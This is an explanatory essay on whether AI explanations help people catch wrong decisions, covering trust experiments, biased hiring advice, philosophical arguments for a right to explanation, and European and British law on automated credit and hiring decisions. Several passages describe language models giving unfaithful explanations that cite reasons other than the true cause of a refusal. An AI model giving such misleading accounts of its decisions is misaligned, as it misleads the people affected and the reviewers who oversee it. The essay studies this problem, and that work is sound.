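Highlighting a path on the maze itself reduced over-reliance on the largest mazes but made no difference on the smallest, which people could easily solve anyway. A path written out in words, such as "left, left, up, right", led to about as much over-reliance as no explanation, even on the largest mazes. The words described the path just as fully, but people had to trace it themselves to find the mistake.

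In another version, the highlighting changed colour where the path crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer. Only 15 people saw this version, so the true rate may not be zero. People also relied less on wrong answers when they earned 50 cents instead of 1 cent for each maze they got right.

Someone who doesn't check an explanation can judge it only by how it reads, and a language model's explanation usually reads well whether or not the answer is right. Fluency is therefore probably more persuasive when checking is hard. The maze experiments don't show this, since people accepted no more wrong answers with written directions than with no explanation, but the directions were lists of turns and so a weak test of fluency.

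A loan refusal is also harder to check than a solution to a maze. A path through a maze is right if it reaches the exit without crossing a wall. An underwriter can confirm the van driver's card debt in a minute, but that doesn't show whether the refusal was right, and it may reassure her when it shouldn't.

### Explanations written by language models

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who couldn't easily check the AI's answers. They showed high school graduates eight science and mathematics problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, each with an answer from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Half the answers were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right.

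There were five groups of 25 people. One saw only the answers, and the others each saw a different kind of explanation as well.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | All judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
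| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

The paper concludes that chains of thought and one-sided arguments make people accept both right and wrong answers, but its figures only partly support this. Chains of thought did not change how often people accepted wrong answers, and one-sided arguments raised the rate by less than 4 percentage points. People accepted wrong answers least often when they were given both sides, which is promising. But the groups were small and the main text reports no significance tests, so chance could explain many of these differences.

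The participants' ratings show more clearly how poorly people can judge faithfulness. After each problem, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes 83 per cent of the time for the one-sided argument and 56.5 per cent for the chain of thought. But a different model wrote the argument after R1 had answered, so it couldn't have been describing how R1 got there. R1 did at least produce the chain of thought on the way to its answer, though it may not have been faithful.

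When people found a chain of thought helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7 per cent of the time, and 55.8 per cent of their judgements were correct. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted the answer 35.6 per cent of the time, and 66.7 per cent of their judgements were correct. They rated helpfulness after judging the answer, so some may have called an explanation helpful because they had already accepted the answer.

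Palod and colleagues also cite Kim and colleagues (2025), who found that language models' explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers to general knowledge questions. Links to sources and inconsistencies within an explanation both reduced reliance on wrong answers. But *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* notes that few people in such studies looked at the evidence behind the links.

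### Reviewers who receive biased advice

Many employers rely on human reviewers to catch an AI system's mistakes. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80 per cent of organisations using AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, the university's researchers (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such a review works when the advice is biased. They asked 528 online participants to screen candidates for 16 occupations, ranging from housekeeper to computer systems analyst. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two white men and two Black, Asian or Hispanic men were equally qualified, and the fifth candidate was clearly unqualified. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate therefore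 had to choose two people from one group and one from the other.

The first round came without AI advice. In later rounds, participants saw which candidates a simulated AI recommended, apparently without any reasons. The researchers based the "moderate" level of bias on how three real language models had ranked résumés, and also tested the same level of bias in the opposite direction. These are the results for the well-paid occupations:

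| AI advice | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often people did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | Equal | 49% |
| Moderately pro-white | 74% | 75% |
| Severely pro-white | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severely against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

When the AI was moderately biased, people's choices were statistically indistinguishable from the AI's. When it was severely biased, they resisted a little but still followed it about nine times out of ten. The researchers had removed the 15 per cent of rounds in which someone chose the unqualified candidate, so that kind of inattention can't explain the result.

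Scepticism protected people from some biases much more than others. Among people who said the recommendations were unimportant to them, severe bias changed decisions by 4 percentage points on average when it matched a common stereotype, such as white men in well-paid jobs, and by 49 points when it went the other way. They may have recognised the familiar bias and missed the unfamiliar one. The language models in the paired résumé tests often favoured women and Black candidates, which a reviewer looking for the usual prejudice might not expect.

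The university also reported that bias fell by 13 per cent when participants first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status, but none of the direct comparisons behind this finding was statistically significant.

The participants weren't professional recruiters, who might do better, but hiring experience made no clear difference in the study. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) also cites research in which even experienced recruiters who doubted AI tools sometimes deferred to the tools' inconsistent recommendations.

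The candidates' equal qualifications may also have made the AI more influential, since following its advice never meant choosing a worse candidate. Real reviewers sometimes have a clear reason to disagree. When they don't, each choice can look reasonable even if the advice is biased overall. The study can't show whether adding reasons to the advice would have helped, but the reasons the models gave in the paired résumé tests didn't mention race.

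### Catching a wrong refusal

An underwriter who reviews the decision to refuse the van driver is in a harder position than most people in these experiments. Half of R1's answers were wrong, so participants had good reason to look for mistakes, whereas an underwriter may uphold dozens of sound refusals before she meets a bad one. She also gets little feedback, because nobody will learn that the applicant would have repaid if she upholds a wrong refusal. The lender will only find out about her mistake if she overturns a refusal and the applicant defaults. People check more carefully when they gain from being right, so a reviewer whose employer judges her on speed and defaults has little reason to look for wrong refusals.

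The lender could do some of the checking for her. For example, its software could rerun each refused application with a different address and show her the new decision beside the model's reasons. Like the change of colour in the maze, this would point to a particular problem so that she didn't have to find it herself. The software could also flag unusual applications, or ask for her own decision before showing her the model's.

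General warnings to be careful are less useful. Bansal and colleagues added an argument for the other answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly, perhaps because doubting an answer doesn't reveal the right one. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study in which measures to make people think harder, such as a delay before they saw the AI's explanation, made them less likely to accept its advice, whether it was wrong or right. A lender that used such a delay might approve some applicants the AI wrongly advised rejecting, but also more people who can't repay.

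### An applicant with one letter

The van driver has a much stronger motive to check the explanation than the underwriter, because she needs the loan. But she can't rerun the model or see anyone else's file, and the facts in her letter are all true.

She can't rely much on her own sense of whether the letter is honest, either. Palod and colleagues cite a study by Sharma and colleagues (2024) in which people who saw one response at a time found responses with unfaithful explanations as trustworthy as responses with genuine ones. Similarly, the two explanations of the janitor's loan decisions looked suspicious only when seen side by side.

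If she could compare her letter with other applicants' letters, she might find that people with similar debts but different addresses got their loans. That would be reason for suspicion but not proof, because those people might differ from her in other ways. The lender has all the files and could make the comparison itself.

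## The case for a right to an explanation, and the case against

The van driver's lender could compare her letter with its other files, but it has little reason to do so for her sake. A right to an explanation would require the lender to tell her why it refused her. Lenders and employers would have to pay for these explanations, and some might have to give up their most accurate models. Supporters of the right therefore have to show what applicants need explanations for, and that no cheaper measure would meet that need.

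### Acting for oneself

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh has made one of the fullest arguments for the right. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, begins with Kafka's novel *The Trial*, in which officials arrest and execute a man without ever telling him the charge. Her modern example is Washington, DC, which in 2009 introduced a model for identifying poor teachers. Teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

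1. People have a weighty interest in "informed self-advocacy", meaning that they can speak up for themselves to those who make decisions about them, and can plan their lives around the rules.
2. Powerful institutions that people can't realistically avoid threaten this interest when their rules are opaque.
3. Explanations protect the interest better than the alternatives do.
4. Explanations don't cost so much that anyone could reasonably reject the duty to give them.
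5. So people have a right to explanations from such institutions.

The van driver might want to object to the lender's rules, meet them, or get a mistake corrected. These aims depend on one another: she would be unwise to spend a year paying off her credit cards if a clerical error could get her next application rejected and she had no way to correct it.

The second premise may apply to her even though she can try another lender. Vredenburgh includes private institutions that distribute things people can hardly do without, and credit and jobs plausibly qualify, even if people could do without any single lender or employer.

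The explanations she has in mind are fairly general. The lender would state its main rules and the reasons for them, along with general facts about what helps people meet them, such as which habits lead to repayment. It could keep using a complicated model if simpler rules roughly matched the model's decisions. This is the weakest part of the proposal, because the simpler rules can be wrong about a particular applicant, as a LIME formula can. Vredenburgh herself says that false explanations are useless or harmful, and she would rule out some opaque systems. In her view, when the stakes are high and a decision harms people or withholds something they are entitled to, an institution may not use a procedure that gives them no chance to understand how to comply.

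### Challenging a refusal

A second argument is that people should be able to challenge wrong decisions, and they can't challenge errors they can't see. Courts already work this way. *The Problem of Opacity* (2020) points out that appeal courts look for errors in the reasons a judge has given, and that a failure to give reasons can itself be a ground of appeal.

But people can sometimes spot an error without an explanation. In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled service jobs he was qualified for, and every employer rejected him. All the applications included a personality test, and a friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint based on little more than the score.

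Vredenburgh, who discusses the case, replies that most applicants don't have a father who is a lawyer. For example, some employers check candidates' credit scores as a sign of trustworthiness. A candidate who learns only that her score counted against her probably won't know what the employer took it to show, or that it is a doubtful guide to character. She needs to know the employer's reason for using the score in order to object to it.

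In another of her cases, people needed only the general rule. An Australian government program looked for overpaid benefits by assuming that people earned their yearly income evenly across the year. If a fruit picker earned $26,000 in six months and nothing in the other six, the program would credit her with $1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, including those when she had no work and rightly claimed benefits. After campaigners publicised the method, people could show that their supposed debts were wrong without knowing anything else about how the program had handled their cases. The van driver's lender couldn't give her a rule like this, because its network has no such simple method.

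If the lender has recorded seven months in her job instead of seven years, she mainly needs to see her file. An explanation would still tell her where to look, which matters because an organisation may hold tens of thousands of items about one person, as Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) note in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. If the facts are all correct and she disputes what the lender concluded from them, seeing the file isn't enough. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, sees no good alternative to an explanation in such cases.

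### Knowing what to change

Wachter and colleagues argue that an explanation should help people act, and that a counterfactual can show them what to change even if nobody understands the model. If they are right, the difficulty of explaining neural networks doesn't excuse a lender from giving applicants an explanation.

The advice may be out of date by the time the applicant has followed it. The van driver could spend a year paying off her cards while the lender retrains its model. Wachter and colleagues suggest that a lender could promise in a contract to approve anyone who meets the stated terms within a set period. The lender could limit its risk by requiring the rest of her file to stay the same. Such a promise would be more useful to her than most explanations, since she could rely on it even if the terms had little to do with why the model rejected her application.

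This advice can differ from the kind Vredenburgh wants. Suppose the model marks down applications that give the employer's name in capital letters. An applicant given a counterfactual explanation would learn to retype the name, which would get her the loan without making her more likely to repay it. If she were given Vredenburgh's general facts about repayment, she might reduce her debts, which would make her a safer borrower but might not change the model's decision. An applicant whose lender uses a poor model needs both kinds of advice, though the two would agree if the model were good.

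### Reasons from people with power

Some philosophers think institutions owe people reasons even when the reasons won't help them. Seth Lazar, whose work Buijsman summarises, holds that power over people must meet standards of legitimacy even when its results are good. On this view, those who use AI systems to govern people's lives must be able to explain their decisions, because otherwise the people they govern lose control over how that power is used. Similarly, a court should hear a defendant even if it could reach the right verdict without doing so.

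This argument covers cases that the others miss. Suppose the lender was right to refuse the van driver, nothing she could change would reverse the decision, and she doesn't plan to apply again. An explanation would have no practical use for her, but she could still resent the lender for not giving one.

However, the argument fits governments better than businesses. Few people would say that a landlord with one flat wrongs the 29 applicants he rejects by not writing to explain why. A lender has more power than that landlord, particularly if most other lenders buy the same model, but less than a court. The argument also doesn't establish how much detail a lender owes an applicant.

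### Whether people explain themselves any better

Human loan officers are opaque too, and psychologists have found that people sincerely give wrong reasons for their own choices. Zerilli and colleagues asked in the title of a 2019 paper whether demanding transparency from algorithms is a double standard. According to Buijsman, the philosopher Alex John London made this charge the same year, asking why AI systems should meet a higher standard than people do. Karlan and Kugelberg add in *No right to an explanation* (2025) that supporters of the right demand more justification for some automated decisions than for similar decisions elsewhere in public policy.

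Vredenburgh can avoid the charge because her argument applies to every opaque institution, whether or not it uses a computer. A loan officer who follows secret rules violates the same right. She also thinks requirements for algorithms should be at least as strict as those for people, because software can produce explanations easily. That now seems too optimistic, since the easy methods often disagree with one another.

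Buijsman replies that although people explain themselves imperfectly, others can judge the reasons they give and decide whether to agree. This is true, but people can judge a language model's paragraph in the same way, and judging it tests only whether the paragraph justifies the refusal.

A better reply to the charge of a double standard is that a lender can find out more about a model than about a loan officer, because it can rerun the model on the same file with one line changed. A fault in a model can also affect every applicant, while one officer's prejudice affects only the applicants she handles. These differences justify asking for more explanation of a model's decisions than of an officer's. But the charge is a fair objection to demanding a complete account of how the model works, because no human decision-maker could give a complete account of their own reasoning either.

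### Accuracy before explanation

London's main argument is that doctors should put accuracy ahead of explainability. Doctors have often used treatments that worked for reasons nobody understood. A hospital that chooses a system it can explain over a more accurate one will miss more illnesses and order more unnecessary tests, and doctors have a duty to prevent such harm.

The argument has some force in lending, where applicants as a group might sensibly prefer a model that wrongly refuses fewer of them to one that explains each refusal better. But a borrower and a lender may want different things, unlike a patient and her doctor, who both want the right diagnosis. Pasquale (2025), in *Data Access and AI Explainability*, points out that a borrower who keeps paying interest and late fees can be more profitable than most others, even if he eventually defaults. A model could be very accurate at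 finding such people, so an applicant can't tell whether a model's accuracy is good for her until she knows what it is predicting.

Buijsman also doubts that a more accurate system always leads to more accurate decisions. He cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 candidates with help from AI. Recruiters whose system was right 85 per cent of the time did worse than those whose system was right 75 per cent of the time, apparently because they made less effort. In another study he cites, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55.5 per cent of the time without help and 53.9 per cent of the time with advice from a system that was right 86 per cent of the time. The advice didn't help because they usually ignored it when they disagreed with it.

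These results show that accuracy alone isn't enough, but they don't show that explanations would fix the problem. Buijsman accepts that common kinds of explanation have done little to improve people's decisions, though a few designed to make checking easier have helped. He also concedes that this reply to London fails if an opaque system still gives better results overall. The reply doesn't apply to a lender whose software refuses applicants without human review.

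It is also unclear how much accuracy a lender would lose by using a model it can explain. Buijsman cites several studies that found no clear trade-off, which supports Rudin's case for scorecards.

### Secrets and gaming

Companies often object that explanations would give away trade secrets. Pasquale reports that at least one European credit bureau has used this defence to limit what it must disclose. The objection is weak against a counterfactual explanation, which shows how the model treats one altered application, because a competitor would need a great many of these to copy the model. Lenders can also reveal something about their general rules without destroying their business. *A right to explanation for algorithmic credit decisions in the UK* (Lui, Lamb and Durodola, 2025) lists the weights in FICO's credit score, including 35 per cent for repayment history and 30 per cent for amounts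 owed, and FICO continues to operate with these weights public. Where details are valuable, the company could show them to an auditor bound by confidentiality.

The other worry is that applicants will game the criteria by meeting them without becoming better borrowers or employees. Retyping an employer's name is gaming, but paying off card debt because the lender says it matters is not, since it makes the applicant safer to lend to. Vredenburgh thinks explanations should encourage changes like paying off debt by telling people what leads to good outcomes, rather than which signs the institution measures.

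Her answer works less well for fraud checks. Telling applicants exactly which inconsistencies make a lender suspect a false income helps liars avoid them and does little for honest people. A lender could reasonably keep such checks secret while disclosing how it treats debt. But a lender that says applicants could game most of its criteria is admitting that those criteria have little to do with repayment.

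### Individual explanations and audits

Edwards and Veale argued in 2017 that a right to an explanation is probably not the remedy people need. The person who has just lost a loan or a job has to exercise the right, and may have little time, money or expertise to do so. An individual explanation can also miss problems that show up only across many cases, such as the effect of religion on Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions. An independent auditor who tests the model or examines its decisions as a whole could find these problems.

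Karlan and Kugelberg conclude more generally that a right to an explanation is usually superfluous, impossible to satisfy or not the best way to get what people want from it. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right. That judgment depends partly on how often lenders and employers make errors that only an explanation would reveal, and nobody knows how often that happens.

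Supporters have proposed ways to reduce the burden on individuals. In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumers' organisation BEUC says regulators should encourage companies to explain decisions without waiting for a request. Vredenburgh proposes providing free experts, like the caseworkers who help people claim welfare benefits. An expert who saw many people's letters could also notice that applicants with Behm's condition kept failing the same test. Pasquale reports that unions and journalists have already used individuals' requests for their data to expose bad practices, so individual rights can supply evidence for wider scrutiny.

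Audits also have limits. An audit that finds a lender's records 99 per cent accurate does not help the applicant whose record is wrong. An auditor also cannot easily check whether the people the lender refused would have repaid. *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) ends by asking whether people should have a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80 per cent of the people it gives an 80 per cent chance of repaying do repay. The lender can check this only for the borrowers it accepts.

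### When the stated reasons are unfaithful

Most arguments for the right assume that the explanation is true. That may not be so if a language model writes it, and how much harm a false explanation does depends on what the applicant wants to do with it.

| What the applicant wants | What she needs | What an unfaithful explanation does |
|---|---|---|
| To correct a wrong record | Her file, and which entries mattered | Sends her to the wrong entries |
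| To get the loan next time | A tested statement of what would change the decision | May cost her a year of useless effort |
| To object to the grounds for the refusal | The true cause | Makes her argue against grounds that played no part |
| To receive the reasons an institution owes her | The true cause, or a rule the lender really applied | Denies her those reasons while appearing to give them |
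| To find out whether the lender discriminates | An audit | Misleads anyone who relies on it instead of testing the model |

For the first of these aims, a false explanation can be worse than none. Suppose the model refused the van driver because the lender has an old address on file for her. If the lender gave no reasons, she might check the whole file. But if its letter wrongly cites her card debt, she will check the debt, find that the figure is correct and give up.

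For the second aim, the lender doesn't need to know the full cause. If it reruns the model and finds that repaying $3,000 would get her the loan, she can use that information even if her address also counted against her. The lender should run this test before sending the letter, because a language model can recommend a change that sounds sensible but makes no difference.

Only the third and fourth aims require knowing the true cause of the refusal. If the applicant's debt and address would each have been enough on their own, changing one item at a time can miss that cause, so the lender would have to test combinations of changes or use a scorecard.

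### Loans and jobs

A lender can usually state a threshold. Under the scorecard in the earlier example, the van driver would pass if she cut her card debt to $8,200, whoever else applied that week. An employer with 200 applicants for ten interviews can't state a fixed threshold, because the result depends on who else applies. It might find that the candidate who came eleventh would have come tenth with one more certificate. But the other candidates may be stronger next time, and if everyone who missed out earns the certificate, 190 of the 200 will still be rejected. The argument that an explanation tells people what to change is therefore much weaker in hiring.

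Vredenburgh uses a similar contrast to defend American law, which requires reasons for every refused loan but generally makes employers justify their hiring only when there is evidence of discrimination. She argues that being refused one loan matters more than being rejected by one employer, and that fair competition for jobs requires only that candidates be equally well informed, not that each reach a particular level of understanding. An employer could largely meet that requirement by telling all candidates its criteria in advance.

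Behm's case shows the limits of this defence. One rejection would have mattered little, but every employer he applied to used a personality test and rejected him. Vredenburgh accepts that, in lending, individual explanations matter less when banks use different scoring models. By the same reasoning, they matter more in hiring when many employers buy the same software.

Cordasco and Véliz argued in 2026 that an explanation is useful for self-advocacy only if it is reliable and someone can check it independently. They argue that, for both people and AI systems, these requirements conflict with accuracy in open-ended decisions, such as some hiring decisions, where the decision-maker has to discover what matters while judging the cases. A recruiter may recognise an excellent candidate for a new kind of job without having been able to list the qualities in advance. If she had to choose only on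 grounds that an outsider could check, she might count years of experience and miss the better person. They conclude that self-advocacy alone can't support a general right to an explanation, though legality, fairness or trust may still require one in particular cases.

This is a good objection to demanding a detailed letter for every rejected candidate, but employers could also use it to excuse decisions that aren't open-ended. Behm was applying for low-skilled service jobs, and an employer that rejects people for a low test score can easily tell them so.

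## What European and British law gives a rejected applicant

If the van driver lived in Vienna, she could write to the lender and ask, for free, why it refused her. The lender would have to answer, normally within a month. The main law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data in the European Union since 2018.

Article 15 lets her see the data the lender holds about her. If the lender made an automated decision about her, it must also give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 gives her a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for her or affects her just as seriously. The regulation's preamble gives two examples of such decisions: the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human involvement.

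A lender may still decide automatically if this is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the applicant explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the applicant ask for a person to intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision. With narrow exceptions, it also may not base the decision on sensitive data such as religion or ethnicity. The sentence about religion that shifted Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions could therefore make a decision unlawful, and the applicant would not learn this from an explanation that left the sentence out.

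Article 22's list of safeguards doesn't mention an explanation. The word appears only in the preamble, which says an applicant should be able "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Courts use the preamble to interpret the articles, but it isn't binding by itself.

### The dispute of 2017

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that the GDPR contains no right to an explanation of a particular decision. The European Parliament had proposed including this right in the binding text, but the final version mentions it only in the preamble, which suggests that the legislators chose not to make it binding. They also pointed out that a lender must give the same "meaningful information" when it first collects someone's data. At that stage there is no decision to explain, so the phrase seems to refer to how the system works in general. On this reading, the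 van driver could learn that the model considers income, debt and address, but not which of them led to her refusal.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year that information is meaningful only if it helps a person use her rights, and that she can't contest a decision without knowing what it was based on. They also doubted that explaining a system is so different from explaining a decision. Someone who knows her own inputs and exactly how the system treats them can work out her result.

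That is true of a scorecard, but the weights of a neural network wouldn't help the van driver understand why she was refused. The dispute therefore mattered most for the systems that are hardest to explain, and the EU's highest court didn't settle it for nearly eight years.

### When a score is already a decision

That court had to decide what counts as an automated decision before it could say what one requires. Many lenders buy a credit score from another company and then make the decision themselves. The best-known such company in Germany is SCHUFA. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* summarises the case of a consumer who was refused credit because of a SCHUFA score and asked the company how it had calculated it. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept secret which items it used and how it weighted them.

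SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. If that were right, the bank alone would owe the applicant an explanation, without knowing how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it (as quoted by the law firm Michalsons) when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), the case was the court's first chance to interpret Article 22 of the GDPR. Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duties in Article 22 therefore fall on the scoring agency as well as the lender.

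The ruling also matters to employers who buy software that ranks candidates. In the University of Washington's experiment, people followed severely biased recommendations about nine times out of ten. If a company's recruiters did the same, it would struggle to deny that they draw strongly on the ranking, so the seller of the software might owe rejected candidates an explanation.

The law is less clear when a lender runs its own model and an underwriter approves each refusal. The lender can say that the underwriter made the decision, which would take it outside Article 22. In their guidelines, European data protection authorities require the review to be more than a token gesture and the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the result. But an underwriter can have both and still approve nearly everything the model proposes.

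### A phone contract for ten euros a month

Arthur Cox, another law firm, notes that the SCHUFA ruling left open how much a company has to explain. The CJEU answered that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The case began when a mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known as CK. Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had calculated automatically that she wasn't creditworthy enough.

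CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to tell her about the logic involved. The company challenged the order, citing trade secrets. In October 2019 an Austrian court found that the company had broken the law, partly because it had explained too little. It had given CK a score and said that it had weighted certain social and demographic data about her equally.

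That decision became final, but the company told CK nothing more. When she asked the city of Vienna to enforce it, the city said the company had already done enough. She went to court again, and this time the judges noticed that the score the company had given her showed very good credit standing, although the assessment behind the refusal had rated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The Vienna court thought there were clear signs that the explanation was contrary to the facts.

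CK's case therefore concerned an explanation that was unfaithful as well as incomplete. The Vienna court asked the CJEU what information she was entitled to, and whether she had to be able to check that the information was true.

The CJEU held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. This supports Selbst and Powles's position, and the court reasoned, much as they had, that people need to understand the reasons for a decision before they can contest it. CK could ask for an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The company also had to explain any difference between its real assessment and the score it had given her.

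The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so a company can't satisfy the law by handing over a complicated formula or a description of every step. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted CK to receive the formula, the value the company gave her for each factor and the ranges of data that receive the same value. These details might help a specialist check the result, but the formula alone would not be an explanation. The law also does not necessarily require a company to disclose its whole algorithm.

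Under the court's ruling, a lender that uses a neural network also can't refuse to explain a decision because the calculation is too complicated. It still has to explain the calculation well enough for the applicant to understand which of her personal data was used. The judgment doesn't address what happens if nobody knows how to do this. Taken literally, it would require a lender in that position to find another way to explain its decisions or stop making them with that model.

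A lender may be able to explain a rejection with a counterfactual. The CJEU said the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. A lender can provide this by rerunning the model with different data, even if it doesn't know how the model works internally. The CJEU evidently thinks some explanations computed after the fact can support a genuine challenge, although *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* claimed they can't.

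The court said the explanation is mainly meant to help people contest decisions, but Freiesleben and colleagues argued that a counterfactual usually shows only that there is an error somewhere nearby. The van driver could therefore receive a lawful explanation that gives her little to argue with. It would be more useful to her as advice about her next application.

### Who gets to see the secrets

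Austrian law had generally denied people access to their data if this would reveal a company's trade secrets. The CJEU held that a country can't impose such a blanket rule. If a company thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides how much she may see.

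This is a sensible compromise, because a company can no longer settle the matter by claiming trade secrets. But an official may see the evidence while the applicant doesn't. CK's expert had also wanted her to have a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. She might have spotted an inconsistency in it. Because the list contains other people's data, an authority or court would have to decide whether she could see it.

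The van driver might also give up, since few people would pursue a case over a phone contract or a van for as long as CK did. More than five years passed between the Austrian decision of 2019 and the CJEU's ruling, and the case then went back to Vienna.

### A second right in the AI Act

An applicant whose refusal went through an underwriter may fall outside the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI systems, is meant to cover her too. Article 86 lets her ask for an explanation if an organisation based its decision on an AI system's output, even if a person had the final say.

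She makes the request to the lender or employer that used the system, not to the company that built it. The decision must have legal effects for her or affect her just as seriously, and she must believe it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers the "high-risk" uses listed in the act's third annex, except for critical infrastructure such as power supply. The list includes software that filters job applications, evaluates candidates or assesses people's creditworthiness, but not software that detects financial fraud.

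The lender must give her a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right, so it fills gaps in the GDPR.

### Whether Article 86 applies yet

Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems. The postponed duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for employment and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

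The Omnibus postpones only the first three sections of the act's third chapter. Article 86, which contains the right to an explanation, is in a different chapter, and the Omnibus doesn't amend it. The right has therefore formally applied since August 2026.

Article 86 probably doesn't help anyone in practice yet. It covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies the systems in the annex as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. An applicant could argue that Article 86 refers to the annex directly, so she can tell which systems it covers without the postponed rule.

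Another change is harder for her to get around. The Omnibus rewrote a transitional rule so that the act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before the postponed duties begin in December 2027 "only if" their designs change significantly from then on. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, reads the rule the same way. The rule covers the organisations that use these systems as well as those that sell them, and it applies to every high-risk system in use today. The table shows what this would mean for private lenders and employers.

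| System | Does Article 86 apply? |
|---|---|
| In use in 2026 and never significantly changed | No |
| In use in 2026, significantly redesigned in 2028 | Yes, after the redesign |
| First sold in 2028 | Yes |
| Bought in 2029, but the same model was on sale in 2026 | No, unless its design has changed significantly |

The last row is based on the preamble to the Omnibus, under which counting starts from the first unit of a given type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

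This reading isn't certain. The transitional rule's stated aim is to spare companies extra requirements and certification, so a court might decide that it was never meant to take away an applicant's right to ask for reasons. The rule also refers to the date when the act's third chapter applies, but that chapter has several application dates. It is also unclear whether retraining a lender's model on new data significantly changes its design. If it doesn't, some applicants could wait many years for the right.

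Loan applicants may get help sooner from the EU's new consumer credit directive, whose rules are due to apply from 20 November 2026. If a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask for human intervention, including a clear explanation of the assessment and its logic. This right, which has no equivalent for job applicants, also covers partly automated processing, so it would still apply if an underwriter signed off on the decision.

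### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The GDPR may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. Under the proposal, a lender could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would abandon the present approach, which prohibits such decisions with limited exceptions.

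The national governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, seem less keen. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early Council text appeared to drop the changes to Article 22's structure. In June, a draft report from the European Parliament largely kept an earlier committee text's safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

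The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026. Neither Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) nor the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* lists Article 22 among the changes. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that the Council and Parliament will start negotiating once Parliament has agreed its own position. The present Article 22 therefore still applies.

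Lewis Silkin reports that another of the Council's proposals would let a company treat a request for data as excessive if it can show "an abusive intention", such as sending many near-identical requests solely to cause harm. A single letter from the van driver wouldn't meet that description. A company might try to use this rule against someone who sends repeated requests to test whether its explanations are consistent, but it would have to prove that harm was the only aim.

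### Britain and Spain

Britain kept the GDPR as national law when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened it by replacing Article 22 with new rules, in force since February 2026. Article 22 prohibited fully automated decisions unless an exception applied. A British lender can now generally make them if it provides certain safeguards, although strict limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as ethnicity or health.

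As safeguards, the lender must give the applicant information about the decision and let her respond to it, contest it and ask for a human to intervene. A decision counts as fully automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what qualifies. The act doesn't expressly require the lender to explain the decision, but the old right to meaningful information about the logic involved remains, so the dispute of 2017 could start again in a British court.

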